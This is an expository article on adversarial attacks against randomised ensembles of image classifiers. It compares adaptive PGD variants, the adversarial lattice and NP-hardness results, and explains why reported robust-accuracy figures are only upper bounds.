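# Attacks on randomised ensembles of classifiers: how adaptive PGD, adaptive Carlini-Wagner, ARC and ARC-R compare, and what a reported robustness figure is worth

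## Randomised ensembles, perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A randomised ensemble holds several classifiers and uses one of them, drawn at random, each time it receives a picture. Researchers proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel them. Papers usually report the strength of such a defence as its robust accuracy, the percentage of the time it still answers correctly under attack, so the figure depends on the attack as well as on the ensemble.

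### What the attacker may change

The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change δ that an attacker adds to a picture x. Without a cap, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which would make the exercise pointless. Most papers measure the size of δ in one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

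Most experiments on randomised ensembles use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value takes one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), who introduced the ARC attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, use radii of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 128/255 in the l2 norm, which they call standard. The l-infinity budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight levels, so a value at level 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136. The l2 budget limits all the changes taken together, so an attacker could move a single value by 128 levels or every value by about 2.3 levels.

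A perturbation that uses the full eight levels everywhere has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of roughly 0.5. In *Randomization matters*, the paper that brought randomised ensembles into this field, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) tried to make l-infinity and l2 budgets comparable by choosing radii that enclose equal volumes, which pairs an l-infinity radius of 0.03 with an l2 radius of 0.8. They also reported results at l2 radii of 0.4 and 0.6. The same classifier kept 60% accuracy at 0.4 and 35% at 0.8, so an l2 accuracy figure is close to useless without its radius.

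### Attacking and training a single classifier

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on a single network, and most attacks on ensembles descend from it. It needs a loss function l, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label y; the usual choice is cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows, for each colour value, which direction of change raises the loss and how fast. Starting from a random δ inside the budget, the l-infinity version repeats one update:

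δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(∇l(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

Each iteration moves every colour value by the step size η in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any total change larger than ε back to ε. For l2 budgets, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and scales δ back to length ε whenever it is longer. Pinot and colleagues ran 100 iterations with η = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, so four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the budget and the remaining iterations correct the direction. The attack reduced their undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 88% to zero.

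Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence for trusting PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. The conjecture is reasonable for the case they studied, one network with one loss. They also noted that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst perturbation.

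The same paper set out adversarial training, the defence that has held up best. Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ to make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst allowed version of each picture:

minimise over θ the average, over training pictures (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of l(θ, x + δ, y)

The trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights on the altered pictures. This lowers accuracy on clean pictures somewhat and makes the network moderately more robust. In the experiments of Pinot and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 83% on clean pictures and 42% under PGD at ε = 8/255.

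### Drawing one member at random

A randomised ensemble consists of M member classifiers f₁, …, f_M and sampling probabilities α₁, …, α_M that add up to one. For each query, the defender draws member fᵢ with probability αᵢ and returns its label. The draw does not depend on the image, so an attacker cannot influence it by changing the image. A randomised ensemble is also called a randomised ensemble classifier (REC) or a finite mixture.

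The older way of combining M classifiers is to run all of them and average their outputs, which takes M times the computation of a single classifier on every query. A randomised ensemble of equally large members runs only one of them per query, so its computation does not grow with the number of members. For ResNet-20, a small network, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports 81 million arithmetic operations per picture for a randomised ensemble of four and 324 million for an averaged one. Both designs use the same amount of memory, since the defender must store all the members. When members disagree, a vote returns the majority's answer, whereas under random drawing a member with probability 0.2 determines a fifth of the answers, whether it is right or wrong.

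Because the answer to a given picture is now a matter of chance, its accuracy is an expected value:

L(x, y, α) = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x) = y}

The indicator 1{·} equals one when member i gives the correct label and zero otherwise. Suppose three members have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a perturbation fools only the second. The expected accuracy on that picture is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. An evaluator can compute this exactly by running each member once and adding the probabilities of those that answer correctly. Random noise can take too many values to list, so evaluators of defences that add it to the picture usually have to estimate the expectation from samples. Pinot and colleagues warn that too small a sample can bias the attack.

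Robust accuracy follows by letting the attacker choose δ for each of the n test pictures:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σⱼ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(xⱼ + δ, yⱼ, α)

Theoretical papers tend to use the adversarial risk, which is one minus this quantity. The minimum is outside the sum over members, so the attacker must choose a single perturbation δ to use against whichever member is drawn. Fooling f₁ with one δ and f₂ with another does not count as fooling both.

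### What the attacker knows

The usual threat model is nearly as favourable to the attacker as it could be. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has the architecture and gradients of every member, knows any preprocessing, and may query the classifier without limit. The attacker also knows the sampling probabilities and lacks only the outcome of the draw, which they can neither predict nor influence.

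Expected accuracy describes a single submission, or the long-run average over many. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who needs only one success and can submit the same picture repeatedly. If the classifier answers correctly with probability p, and each query uses a fresh random draw, it answers N queries in a row correctly with probability p to the power N. For a perturbation that fools one of two equally likely members, p is one half, so the ensemble has a one-in-eight chance of answering three submissions correctly. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker. The paper's experiments covered randomised smoothing, which takes a majority label over noisy copies of a picture, but the arithmetic holds for any defence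 with a fresh draw per query. Where a single wrong answer is enough to cause harm, as it might be in malware detection, expected accuracy overstates the robustness of a randomised ensemble.

### Why anyone randomises

The theoretical case for randomised ensembles comes from game theory. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates most of the idea with a small example. The data are points on a line. Half sit at 0 and have the label −1, while a quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Classifier f₁ answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ answers +1 only to the right of +1/2. The attacker can make either classifier alone misclassify every point. If a coin flip decides which classifier is used, the attacker still always succeeds on the two outer groups, but can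 move a point at 0 either left, which fools f₁, or right, which fools f₂, but not both. The attack on those points therefore works half the time, and the adversarial risk drops from 1 to 3/4.

Pinot and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for problems with two classes. They take any deterministic classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and let h₂ be the classifier that does best against that attack. A mixture of the two, with suitable weights, has a lower adversarial risk than h₁ alone. Mixing gives the attacker more weak points to target, since h₂ has its own, but an attack on any of them succeeds only part of the time. In their illustration, the attacker succeeds 8 times against the original classifier, 7 times after adversarial training and 6.5 times on average against the mixture.

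The theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomise and incurs a small penalty for altering pictures, either for each one altered or for the distance moved. Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty, allowed the attacker to randomise, and showed that the game then always has approximate equilibria in which the defender mixes classifiers. Their result concerns the best mixture over a whole family of classifiers, so it gives no assurance about a particular trained ensemble.

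Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that a randomised ensemble's adversarial risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average "matching penny gap". For each picture, this gap is the total probability of the members that an attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool together. Randomising therefore beats the best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. The same researchers also proved that, with two classes, some deterministic weighted vote always does at least as well as a given randomised ensemble. That weakens the case for randomness, though a weighted vote needs more computation because it has to run every member. The objection does not carry over to problems with more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in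 Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

There is still a decent argument that randomised ensembles can improve robustness, and they have a clear practical advantage in computation. Whether a particular ensemble improves robustness depends on whether its members have different weak points, and much of the work on training these ensembles is meant to achieve that.

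### Ways of training the members

Boosted adversarial training (BAT), the method of Pinot and colleagues, produces two members. It trains the first adversarially and the second normally on adversarial examples computed against the first. The first member gets most of the sampling probability, 0.8 in the original experiments. Those experiments reported large robustness gains that disappeared under later attacks. A simpler method, independent adversarial training (IAT), trains every member adversarially from a different random start and does nothing else to make the members differ.

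Four other methods aim directly at diversity to reduce transfer, which is the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. GAL pushes the members' gradients to point in different directions. ADP rewards differences in the members' predictions for labels below the top one. DVERGE uses an adversarial objective to make members rely on different non-robust features, which are patterns that help classify clean pictures but that small perturbations can overturn. TRS trains for smooth members and dissimilar gradients, based on a proof that low transfer requires both. None of the four was designed for random drawing, but anyone can draw at random among the trained members.

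MRBoost-R is derived in the same way from MRBoost, a boosting method for averaged ensembles; the R indicates that members are drawn at random instead. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) designed BARRE specifically for random drawing. BARRE adds members one at a time, initialises each with the previous member's weights, and trains it on adversarial examples against the whole ensemble so far, including the new member. It also periodically recomputes the sampling probabilities.

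### An attack gives only an upper bound

All these methods get their scores from attacks, and the definition of robust accuracy limits what such a score can establish. It contains a minimum over every perturbation in the budget, and no evaluator can try them all. An attack supplies one perturbation per picture. The expected accuracy at that perturbation may equal the minimum or lie above it, but cannot lie below:

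robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δⱼ, yⱼ, α), for whatever δⱼ within the budget the attack returns

Finding the perturbation that minimises an ensemble's accuracy is computationally hard even when the members are linear, so in practice the gap between an attack's result and the true minimum is unknown. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) notes that evaluators of randomised defences have misjudged this gap often enough that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, treats randomness as a reason to exclude a defence. If an attack reduces an ensemble's accuracy to 60%, the ensemble's true robust accuracy is at most 60% and may be far lower.

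## What an attacker of a randomised ensemble has to solve

For a single image x, the attacker wants the perturbation δ within the budget ε that makes a wrong answer most likely. The chance of a wrong answer is one minus the expected accuracy L, which is the total probability of the members that δ fools:

error(δ) = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y}

Meunier and colleagues note that a single well-chosen perturbation is enough when the sampling probabilities are fixed. Randomising the attack helps only against a defender who can change those probabilities in response.

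### A count of fooled members

The error is a weighted count, so it changes only where δ crosses a member's decision boundary. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, which gives gradient methods no direction to follow. Attackers therefore replace the count with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, usually averaged over the members.

Against one classifier the replacement does little harm, because raising the loss far enough changes the label. Against several members, the average loss and the number of members fooled can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are two equally likely members and two classes, so that a cross-entropy above 0.69 means a wrong label. One perturbation raises both members' losses to 0.6 and fools neither. Another gives losses of 0.8 and 0.1, which fools one member and so causes an error half the time. An attacker who maximises the average loss would choose the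 first perturbation, because its average is 0.6 and the second's is 0.45.

The count also takes only a limited number of values. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) describe each perturbation by a string of M zeros and ones, with a one for every member it fools. There are at most 2^M such strings, or eight for three members. The attacker must find which strings occur within the budget and pick the one whose fooled members have the largest total sampling probability. Which strings occur depends on the image, the members and the budget, but not on the sampling probabilities. A defender who changes those probabilities changes each string's value to the attacker without ruling any out.

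### An example with two members

In an example invented for illustration, the image sits at the origin of a plane, so a perturbation is a pair of numbers (δ₁, δ₂). The ensemble has two linear members that sort images into two classes, and the defender draws each member half the time. A perturbation fools member 1 when δ₁ is greater than 0.8 and member 2 when δ₂ is greater than 0.8. The members' weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have length one, so each boundary lies 0.8 from the image.

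With an l2 budget of 1.0, the attacker can reach any point within 1.0 of the origin. The perturbation (0.9, 0) fools member 1 and (0, 0.9) fools member 2. To fool both, the attacker has to go beyond the corner (0.8, 0.8), which is 1.13 from the origin and so out of reach, and the true robust accuracy is therefore 50%. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can fool both members with the perturbation (0.82, 0.82), and the true robust accuracy is 0%.

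| l2 budget | Members the attacker can fool | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.8 | none | 100% |
| above 0.8, up to 1.13 | either one, but not both | 50% |
| above 1.13 | both at once | 0% |

The middle row no longer applies under an l-infinity budget. The attacker can then reach any point in a square, and the change (0.81, 0.81) has a size of only 0.81. Any budget large enough to fool one member is large enough to fool both, so choosing a member at random does not make this pair more robust.

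### Vulnerability regions and alignment

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the set of allowed perturbations that fool a member its vulnerability region. In the example with budget 1.0, member 1's region is the slice of the disc to the right of δ₁ = 0.8, and member 2's is the slice above δ₂ = 0.8. These slices do not touch, but at budget 1.2 they overlap in a small patch next to the corner where δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.8. The patch is less than 0.1 wide and has about a thousandth of the disc's area. A perturbation inside it fools both members and lowers accuracy from 50% to 0%, but an attack can easily miss it.

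An earlier version of the lattice paper, by Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023), *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, goes through the possible arrangements of two regions around an image that both members classify correctly:

- If neither member has a vulnerability region, no attack can cause an error.
- If only one member has a region, the attacker should ignore the other member, and the error equals the vulnerable member's sampling probability.
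- If both have regions that do not overlap, the attacker should pick the member with the higher probability. Pushing against both at once will most likely fool neither.
- If the regions overlap, the attacker should aim for the overlap, where the error is 1.

The best tactic against separate regions therefore works poorly against overlapping ones, and the attacker does not know in advance which arrangement applies to a given image.

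Alignment describes how far the members' weak directions agree. A linear member's weak direction is the shortest way to its boundary, which is straight along the first axis for member 1 and straight along the second for member 2. These directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that they form an angle θ, with both boundaries still 0.8 away. The shortest perturbation that reaches both boundaries then has length

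0.8 / cos(θ/2)

At 0 degrees the members share one boundary, and a perturbation of length 0.8 fools both. The length needed rises to 0.92 at 60 degrees, 1.13 at 90 and 1.6 at 120, and at 180 degrees no perturbation fools both. A budget of 1.0 is enough to fool both members up to an angle of about 74 degrees, and a budget of 1.2 up to about 96 degrees. Alignment has to be judged against the budget, because the same pair can be safe from a joint attack at one budget and exposed at a slightly larger one.

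When the angle between the two weak directions is small, a step halfway between them fools both members. At 90 degrees and budget 1.0, the same step ends at (0.71, 0.71) and fools neither, which is a problem for any attack that follows an average of the members' gradients. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues test attacks in this kind of setup by rotating one of two linear members from 0 to 180 degrees and comparing each attack's error with the best possible one.

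The calculation also shows how adding members could help a defender. If k members have weak directions at right angles to one another and boundaries 0.8 away, fooling all of them takes a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.8 times the square root of k. A budget of 1.2 is then enough to fool any two members at once, but not three. Four such members, drawn with equal probability, would keep 50% accuracy, and eight would keep 75%. Training methods that push members' gradients apart are meant to bring an ensemble closer to this arrangement. In neural networks, however, the weak directions change from point to point, so the angle between two members' gradients at the original image is only a rough guide to where their vulnerability regions meet.

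### Which members the attacker can fool together

When an ensemble has more than two members, the attacker needs to know which groups of them have a common vulnerability region. The 2025 lattice paper illustrates this with four members. One perturbation fools members 1, 2 and 3 together, another fools 1 and 4, and a third fools 3 and 4. No perturbation fools 2 and 4 together, or 1, 3 and 4 together.

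These groups are ordered by inclusion. If one perturbation fools a group and another fools the same group plus a further member, the attacker prefers the larger group, because the extra member adds its sampling probability to the error. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the resulting structure the adversarial lattice of the ensemble at that image. The empty group is at the bottom, single members are above it, and larger groups are higher up. The structure is only a lower semilattice, because two groups in it need not have a common group above them. In the example, the attacker can fool members 1 and 4 together, or 3 and 4 together, but not all three.

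The 2023 version of the paper defines a group's common region as all perturbations that fool every member of the group, whether or not they fool other members of the ensemble. The 2025 version includes only perturbations that fool no other members. Its diagram therefore omits the pair 2 and 3, because every perturbation that fools both also fools member 1. Both definitions give the same groups at the top of the lattice, which are the ones that matter to an attacker.

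The order does not determine which of the top groups is best. Suppose members 1 to 4 have sampling probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Fooling 1, 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.6, fooling 1 and 4 gives 0.5, and fooling 3 and 4 gives 0.7, so the best choice is a pair, even though the attacker could fool three members. With equal probabilities, the group of three would be best, with an error of 0.75 against 0.5 for either pair.

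### Consistent, maximal and optimal attacks

Three guarantees of increasing strength follow from this picture. Each has to hold for every ensemble of the kind considered and for every image.

A **consistent** attack lowers the ensemble's accuracy on a correctly classified image whenever some allowed perturbation can. The idea comes from the 2022 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, who proved that PGD is not consistent against randomised ensembles of linear classifiers, so it may fail to find a fooling perturbation even when one exists. The lattice papers call such an attack "effective".

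A **maximal** attack returns a perturbation that fools a group of classifiers at the top of some branch of the lattice, so no perturbation within the budget could fool the whole group and another classifier as well. Every maximal attack is also consistent, because an attack that fools no classifier when it could have fooled one has not reached the top of a branch.

An **optimal** attack causes the largest possible error. If every member has a positive sampling probability, an optimal attack is also maximal, because fooling any additional member would increase the error.

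In the four-member example, a consistent attack might fool only member 1 and leave the accuracy at 90%. A maximal attack might stop at members 1 and 4, which leaves 50%, while an optimal attack brings the accuracy down to 30%. The gap between consistency and the stronger guarantees tends to widen as the ensemble grows, because a consistent attack is only guaranteed to fool one member. In the two-member example, an attack with any of the three guarantees brings the accuracy down to 50% at budget 1.0. At budget 1.2, a consistent attack may still stop at 50%, but a maximal one has to reach 0%.

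An attack without any of these guarantees can still find the best perturbation on many images. Researchers have proved guarantees for particular attacks only when the ensemble's members are linear, so for neural networks the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

When there are two classes and the members are linear, the attacker's difficulty is in choosing which group of members to fool. Fooling a chosen group is easy. Each member in it puts one linear inequality on δ, so the perturbations that fool the whole group form a convex region. Standard optimisation methods can find a point in that region within the budget or show that none exists.

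When an ensemble has only a few linear classifiers, an attacker can search every combination of labels they could assign. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) shows that M linear classifiers with k classes divide the space of perturbed images into at most k^M convex regions, one for each combination. The attacker finds the shortest perturbation into each region, discards those that exceed the budget, and keeps the one that causes the largest error. For a fixed number of members, the work grows only polynomially with the size of the image. Five members need 32 searches with two classes and 100,000 with ten, while twenty members with two classes need more than a million.

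Perdomo and Singer ran this exact search on five linear classifiers of handwritten digits, each trained on a random quarter of the pixels to make them differ. They used 100 images from three classes that all five classified correctly. At an l2 budget of 1.3, the best single perturbation per image reduced the average accuracy of the five to 12%. Attacking a classifier with their averaged weights reduced the five classifiers' average accuracy only to 31.4%. An ensemble that draws one of the five with equal probability has a true robust accuracy of 12% on these images, so an evaluator who relied on the averaged classifier would have reported more than two and a half times the correct figure.

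Exhaustive search becomes infeasible as the number of members grows, and probably no method avoids this in every case, because the attacker's problem is at least as hard as a familiar one in machine learning: finding the linear separator that puts as many labelled points as possible on the correct side. If point zₖ has label sₖ, equal to +1 or −1, a separator with weight vector w classifies it correctly when sₖ⟨w, zₖ⟩ > 0, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If each point is replaced with a linear member that a perturbation δ fools when sₖ⟨δ, zₖ⟩ > 0, then δ takes the place of w, and fooling a member corresponds to classifying a point correctly. An algorithm that always fooled the largest possible number of members would therefore always find the separator with the fewest mistakes.

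Finding a separator is easy if a perfect one exists, just as fooling all the members is easy if their regions share a point. When no perfect separator exists, minimising the number of mistakes is NP-hard: a fast algorithm for every case would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which none is known.

Meunier and colleagues use this correspondence to argue briefly that attacking a randomised ensemble is NP-hard. They assume two classes, equal sampling probabilities, an l2 budget and linear members whose boundaries all pass through the image. Shrinking a perturbation therefore does not change which members it fools, so the size of the budget does not matter. They count a member as fooled when an inner product is less than or equal to zero, but the zero perturbation would then fool every member, so the inequality has to be strict.

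The 2025 theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also assumes two classes and equal probabilities, but it is more general because it lets the boundaries lie at any distance from the image and covers every lp norm with p greater than 1. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some vector satisfies at least a given fraction of a list of linear inequalities. It turns each inequality into a member of the ensemble that a perturbation fools by satisfying the inequality, then picks a budget large enough to reach every region between the boundaries. The theorem therefore shows that some budget is hard for such an ensemble, but not that every budget is. The result is not limited to large perturbations, because dividing every boundary's distance from the image by some factor divides the required budget by the same factor.

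Perdomo and Singer proved in 2019 that it is NP-complete to find a perturbation whose error equals a given number B exactly, which is a different problem from finding the largest error. In their construction, a perturbation fools member i when its i-th coordinate is positive, so the attacker can fool any group of members and no others. Reaching exactly B then means finding a group whose sampling probabilities add up to B, which is the subset-sum problem. The largest error is easy to reach in this construction, because raising every coordinate slightly fools all the members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe Perdomo and Singer's theorem as a weaker version of their own.

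All three results concern the worst case as the number of members grows, but published ensembles are small. Those in the 2025 experiments have three, five or eight members, so there are at most 256 groups to consider. The greater obstacle in practice is that the members are neural networks, whose vulnerability regions are not convex. A search may therefore miss a group's common point even when one exists. An evaluator could try all 256 groups of an eight-member ensemble and still have only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

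## Adaptive PGD: following the average gradient of the members

Adaptive PGD replaces the count of fooled members with a smooth average over the whole ensemble and runs ordinary PGD on that average, which avoids the search over groups of members. Each step needs a gradient from every member, so attacking an ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much computation as attacking one of them. Pinot and colleagues evaluated BAT with an attack of this kind, and later papers on randomised ensembles use it as a baseline.

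### Expectation over transformation

The averaging idea comes from attacks on a different randomised defence, in which the defender alters each picture at random, for example by resizing it, before a single network classifies it. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a step that works against one alteration may fail against the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner dealt with this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by using expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is the random alteration and f the network, the attacker optimises the expected output over all alterations. Gradient methods still apply, because the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradients:

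∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker draws several alterations and averages the gradients they produce.

According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, EOT was originally a way to make adversarial examples that survive changes in the physical world. Pinot and colleagues adapted it to randomised ensembles, where the random element is the choice of member. The attacker can therefore compute the expectation exactly, as a weighted sum of M terms, without sampling. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute the method's weakness to its use of cross-entropy in place of the count of fooled members.

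### Averaging losses, logits or softmax outputs

A network first computes one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss (CE) is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. An attacker can average the members at any of these three stages. With zᵢ for member i's logits and pᵢ for its softmax outputs, the gradient g is one of the following:

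averaged losses: g = ∇ Σᵢ αᵢ CE(zᵢ(x + δ), y)

averaged logits: g = ∇ CE( Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ(x + δ), y )

averaged softmax outputs: g = ∇ [ −log Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x + δ)_y ]

The subscript y selects the probability of the correct label. The attacker uses g in the PGD update instead of a single network's gradient.

For a single member the three formulas are identical. For several, they differ in how much each member contributes to the gradient.

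Averaging losses gives every member a fixed weight αᵢ, however wrong its answer already is. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attacker can keep raising the average by making an already fooled member more wrong. For example, a BAT ensemble might pick its first member with probability 0.9 and its second, which is easy to fool, with probability 0.1. Once the second member is fooled, raising its loss from 1 to 21 adds 2 to the average but changes no answers. Raising the first member's loss from 0.2 to 2 adds only 1.62, but it cuts that member's probability for the correct label from 82% to 14%, which is usually enough to fool it.

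Averaging logits gives more weight to members whose logits are large. Suppose two equally likely members give the correct label leads of 2 and 20 over the same runner-up. Halving the second member's lead lowers the average lead by 5 but fools neither member, while cutting the first member's lead from 2 to −1 fools that member but lowers the average by only 1.5.

With averaged softmax outputs, the weights adjust themselves. Working out the derivative gives

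g = Σᵢ rᵢ ∇CE(zᵢ(x + δ), y), where rᵢ = αᵢ pᵢ,y / Σⱼ αⱼ pⱼ,y

Each member's weight is now its share of the probability that the ensemble still gives the correct label. If the BAT ensemble's first member gives the correct label 60% and its fooled second member gives it 1%, the second member's weight is about 0.2%, so the attacker is in effect attacking only the first member. This average has a weakness because softmax flattens out. When a member is almost certain of the correct label, its gradient is close to zero and the attacker may make little progress against it.

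Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, measured how much the choice of average can matter. They trained a BAT ensemble of two nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, which scored 79.08% on clean pictures. Its accuracy was 60.72% under PGD on averaged logits, but 37.37% under PGD on averaged softmax outputs. A single adversarially trained network of the same design kept 45.08% under PGD, so the ensemble's apparent advantage disappeared under the stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first attack combining the members' logits when the defender combines their predictions.

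The gap is much smaller when all the members are adversarially trained. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) attacked nine such ensembles, trained with IAT, MRBoost or BARRE, using both averaged losses and averaged softmax outputs. The accuracies under the two attacks never differed by more than half a percentage point. These ensembles have no member that is trivial to fool, so using fixed weights wastes less of the attack.

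The ranking is different when the defence randomly alters the picture. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that averaging logits consistently gave the strongest attacks, ahead of averaging softmax outputs. In that setting, one network produces all the logits, so their scales are comparable. Pinot and colleagues likewise said that averaging logits suits a network with added noise, but that two separately trained members can return very different logits for the same picture. Evaluators of a randomised ensemble can run all three versions and keep, for each picture, the perturbation that gives the lowest expected accuracy.

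### Taking one step, or attacking one member

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that takes a single step to the edge of the l-infinity budget:

δ = ε · sign(g)

AFGSM is its adaptive version, which computes g from an average over the members. It is fast, but the gradient at the original image is often a poor guide to the gradient at the edge of the budget. On the nine ensembles in the 2023 experiments, AFGSM left accuracy 8 to 12 points higher than PGD on averaged losses did. AFGSM is useful mainly as a check, since an iterative attack that does no better than a single step probably has a fault.

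An attacker can also do without averages. In the simplest version, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) label plain "PGD", the attacker draws member j with probability αⱼ, runs PGD on it and submits the resulting perturbation δⱼ. The defender draws a member independently, so the expected accuracy is

Σⱼ αⱼ L(x + δⱼ, y, α)

This is an average over M perturbations, and the best of them does at least as well. An attacker who can run PGD M times should therefore keep the perturbation that gives the lowest expected accuracy instead of picking one at random. Either way, the method depends on transfer between members. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE, each of which misclassified all of its own adversarial examples but correctly classified about 87% of those made for the others. If the defender draws each network with equal probability, an attack on any one of them leaves an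 accuracy of about 58%.

PGD-1 targets only the first member, which in a BAT ensemble is the robust member and the one sampled most often. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that it was much stronger than PGD on averaged losses or logits when the first member's sampling probability was between 0.8 and 1. Similarly, on Zhang and colleagues' BAT ensemble, adversarial examples for the first member alone reduced accuracy to 54.60%, about six points lower than attacking the averaged logits did.

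These results should have cast doubt on the BAT figures even without a new attack. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's l-infinity ensembles, the first member had a sampling probability of about 0.9 and, on its own, an accuracy of 45.66% under PGD. Even if the second member classified all of those attacked pictures correctly, the ensemble's expected accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 100, or about 51%, which is lower than the 61.10% obtained with PGD on averaged losses.

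### One abbreviation for several attacks

In this literature, APGD usually stands for adaptive PGD. Elsewhere it stands for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets step sizes automatically. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, includes two versions of Auto-PGD, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, which use different loss functions. Automatic step sizes do not account for the random choice of member, so a figure labelled "APGD" may not come from an attack adapted to the ensemble.

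The suffixes are unreliable too. The L in "APGD-L" stands for logits in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper and for loss in their 2023 paper. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use EOL-PGD for the expectation of the loss and LOE-PGD for the loss of the expected output, where "output" could mean either logits or softmax outputs.

| What the attacker averages | Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) | Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) | Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) |
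|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | APGD | APGD-L | EOL-PGD |
| Logits | APGD-L | – | LOE-PGD |
| Softmax outputs | – | APGD-S | LOE-PGD |

Pinot and colleagues averaged the members' logits in their PGD attack. The supplement to their paper says that the attack took the gradient of the loss "of the expected logits", and a footnote in the main text calls this more effective than averaging losses. Zhang and colleagues also attribute averaged logits to them, but both papers by Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute averaged losses. Pinot and colleagues used averaged losses only in their Carlini-Wagner attack, which they ran with both averages, keeping the perturbation with the larger expected error.

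Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried averaged logits on their own BAT ensembles and found little or no difference from averaged losses, so the misattribution is not evidence that the defence works.

### The classifier that adaptive PGD really attacks

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 analysis shows what the averaged gradient does when there are two classes and the members are linear. Let member i have the score fᵢ(x) = ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ, where a positive score means label +1 and any other score means label −1. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is

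∇CEᵢ = −y λᵢ wᵢ, where λᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(y fᵢ(x + δ)))

The factor λᵢ is the probability that the member gives to the wrong label, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

g = −y w̄, where w̄ = Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

For a single linear classifier with weight vector w̄ and any bias, the gradient of the loss is −y w̄ times a positive number. PGD discards that number because it uses only the signs of the gradient or its direction, so one step of PGD on this auxiliary classifier gives the same δ as one step of adaptive PGD on the ensemble. The same holds at every later step, with a new auxiliary classifier each time because the λᵢ change as δ moves. From the same starting point, adaptive PGD on the ensemble therefore produces the same perturbations as PGD on a sequence of auxiliary classifiers, none of which has to be a member of the ensemble.

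The other two averages lead to the same conclusion with different weights. For averaged softmax outputs, the weight on wᵢ is proportional to αᵢ λᵢ (1 − λᵢ), which for a given αᵢ is largest when the member assigns the two classes equal probability. For averaged logits, w̄ is always Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ. The auxiliary classifier is then the conventional ensemble that runs every member and averages their scores, so the attacker is testing a different defence from the one in use. Perdomo and Singer warned in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers "may be arbitrarily ineffective".

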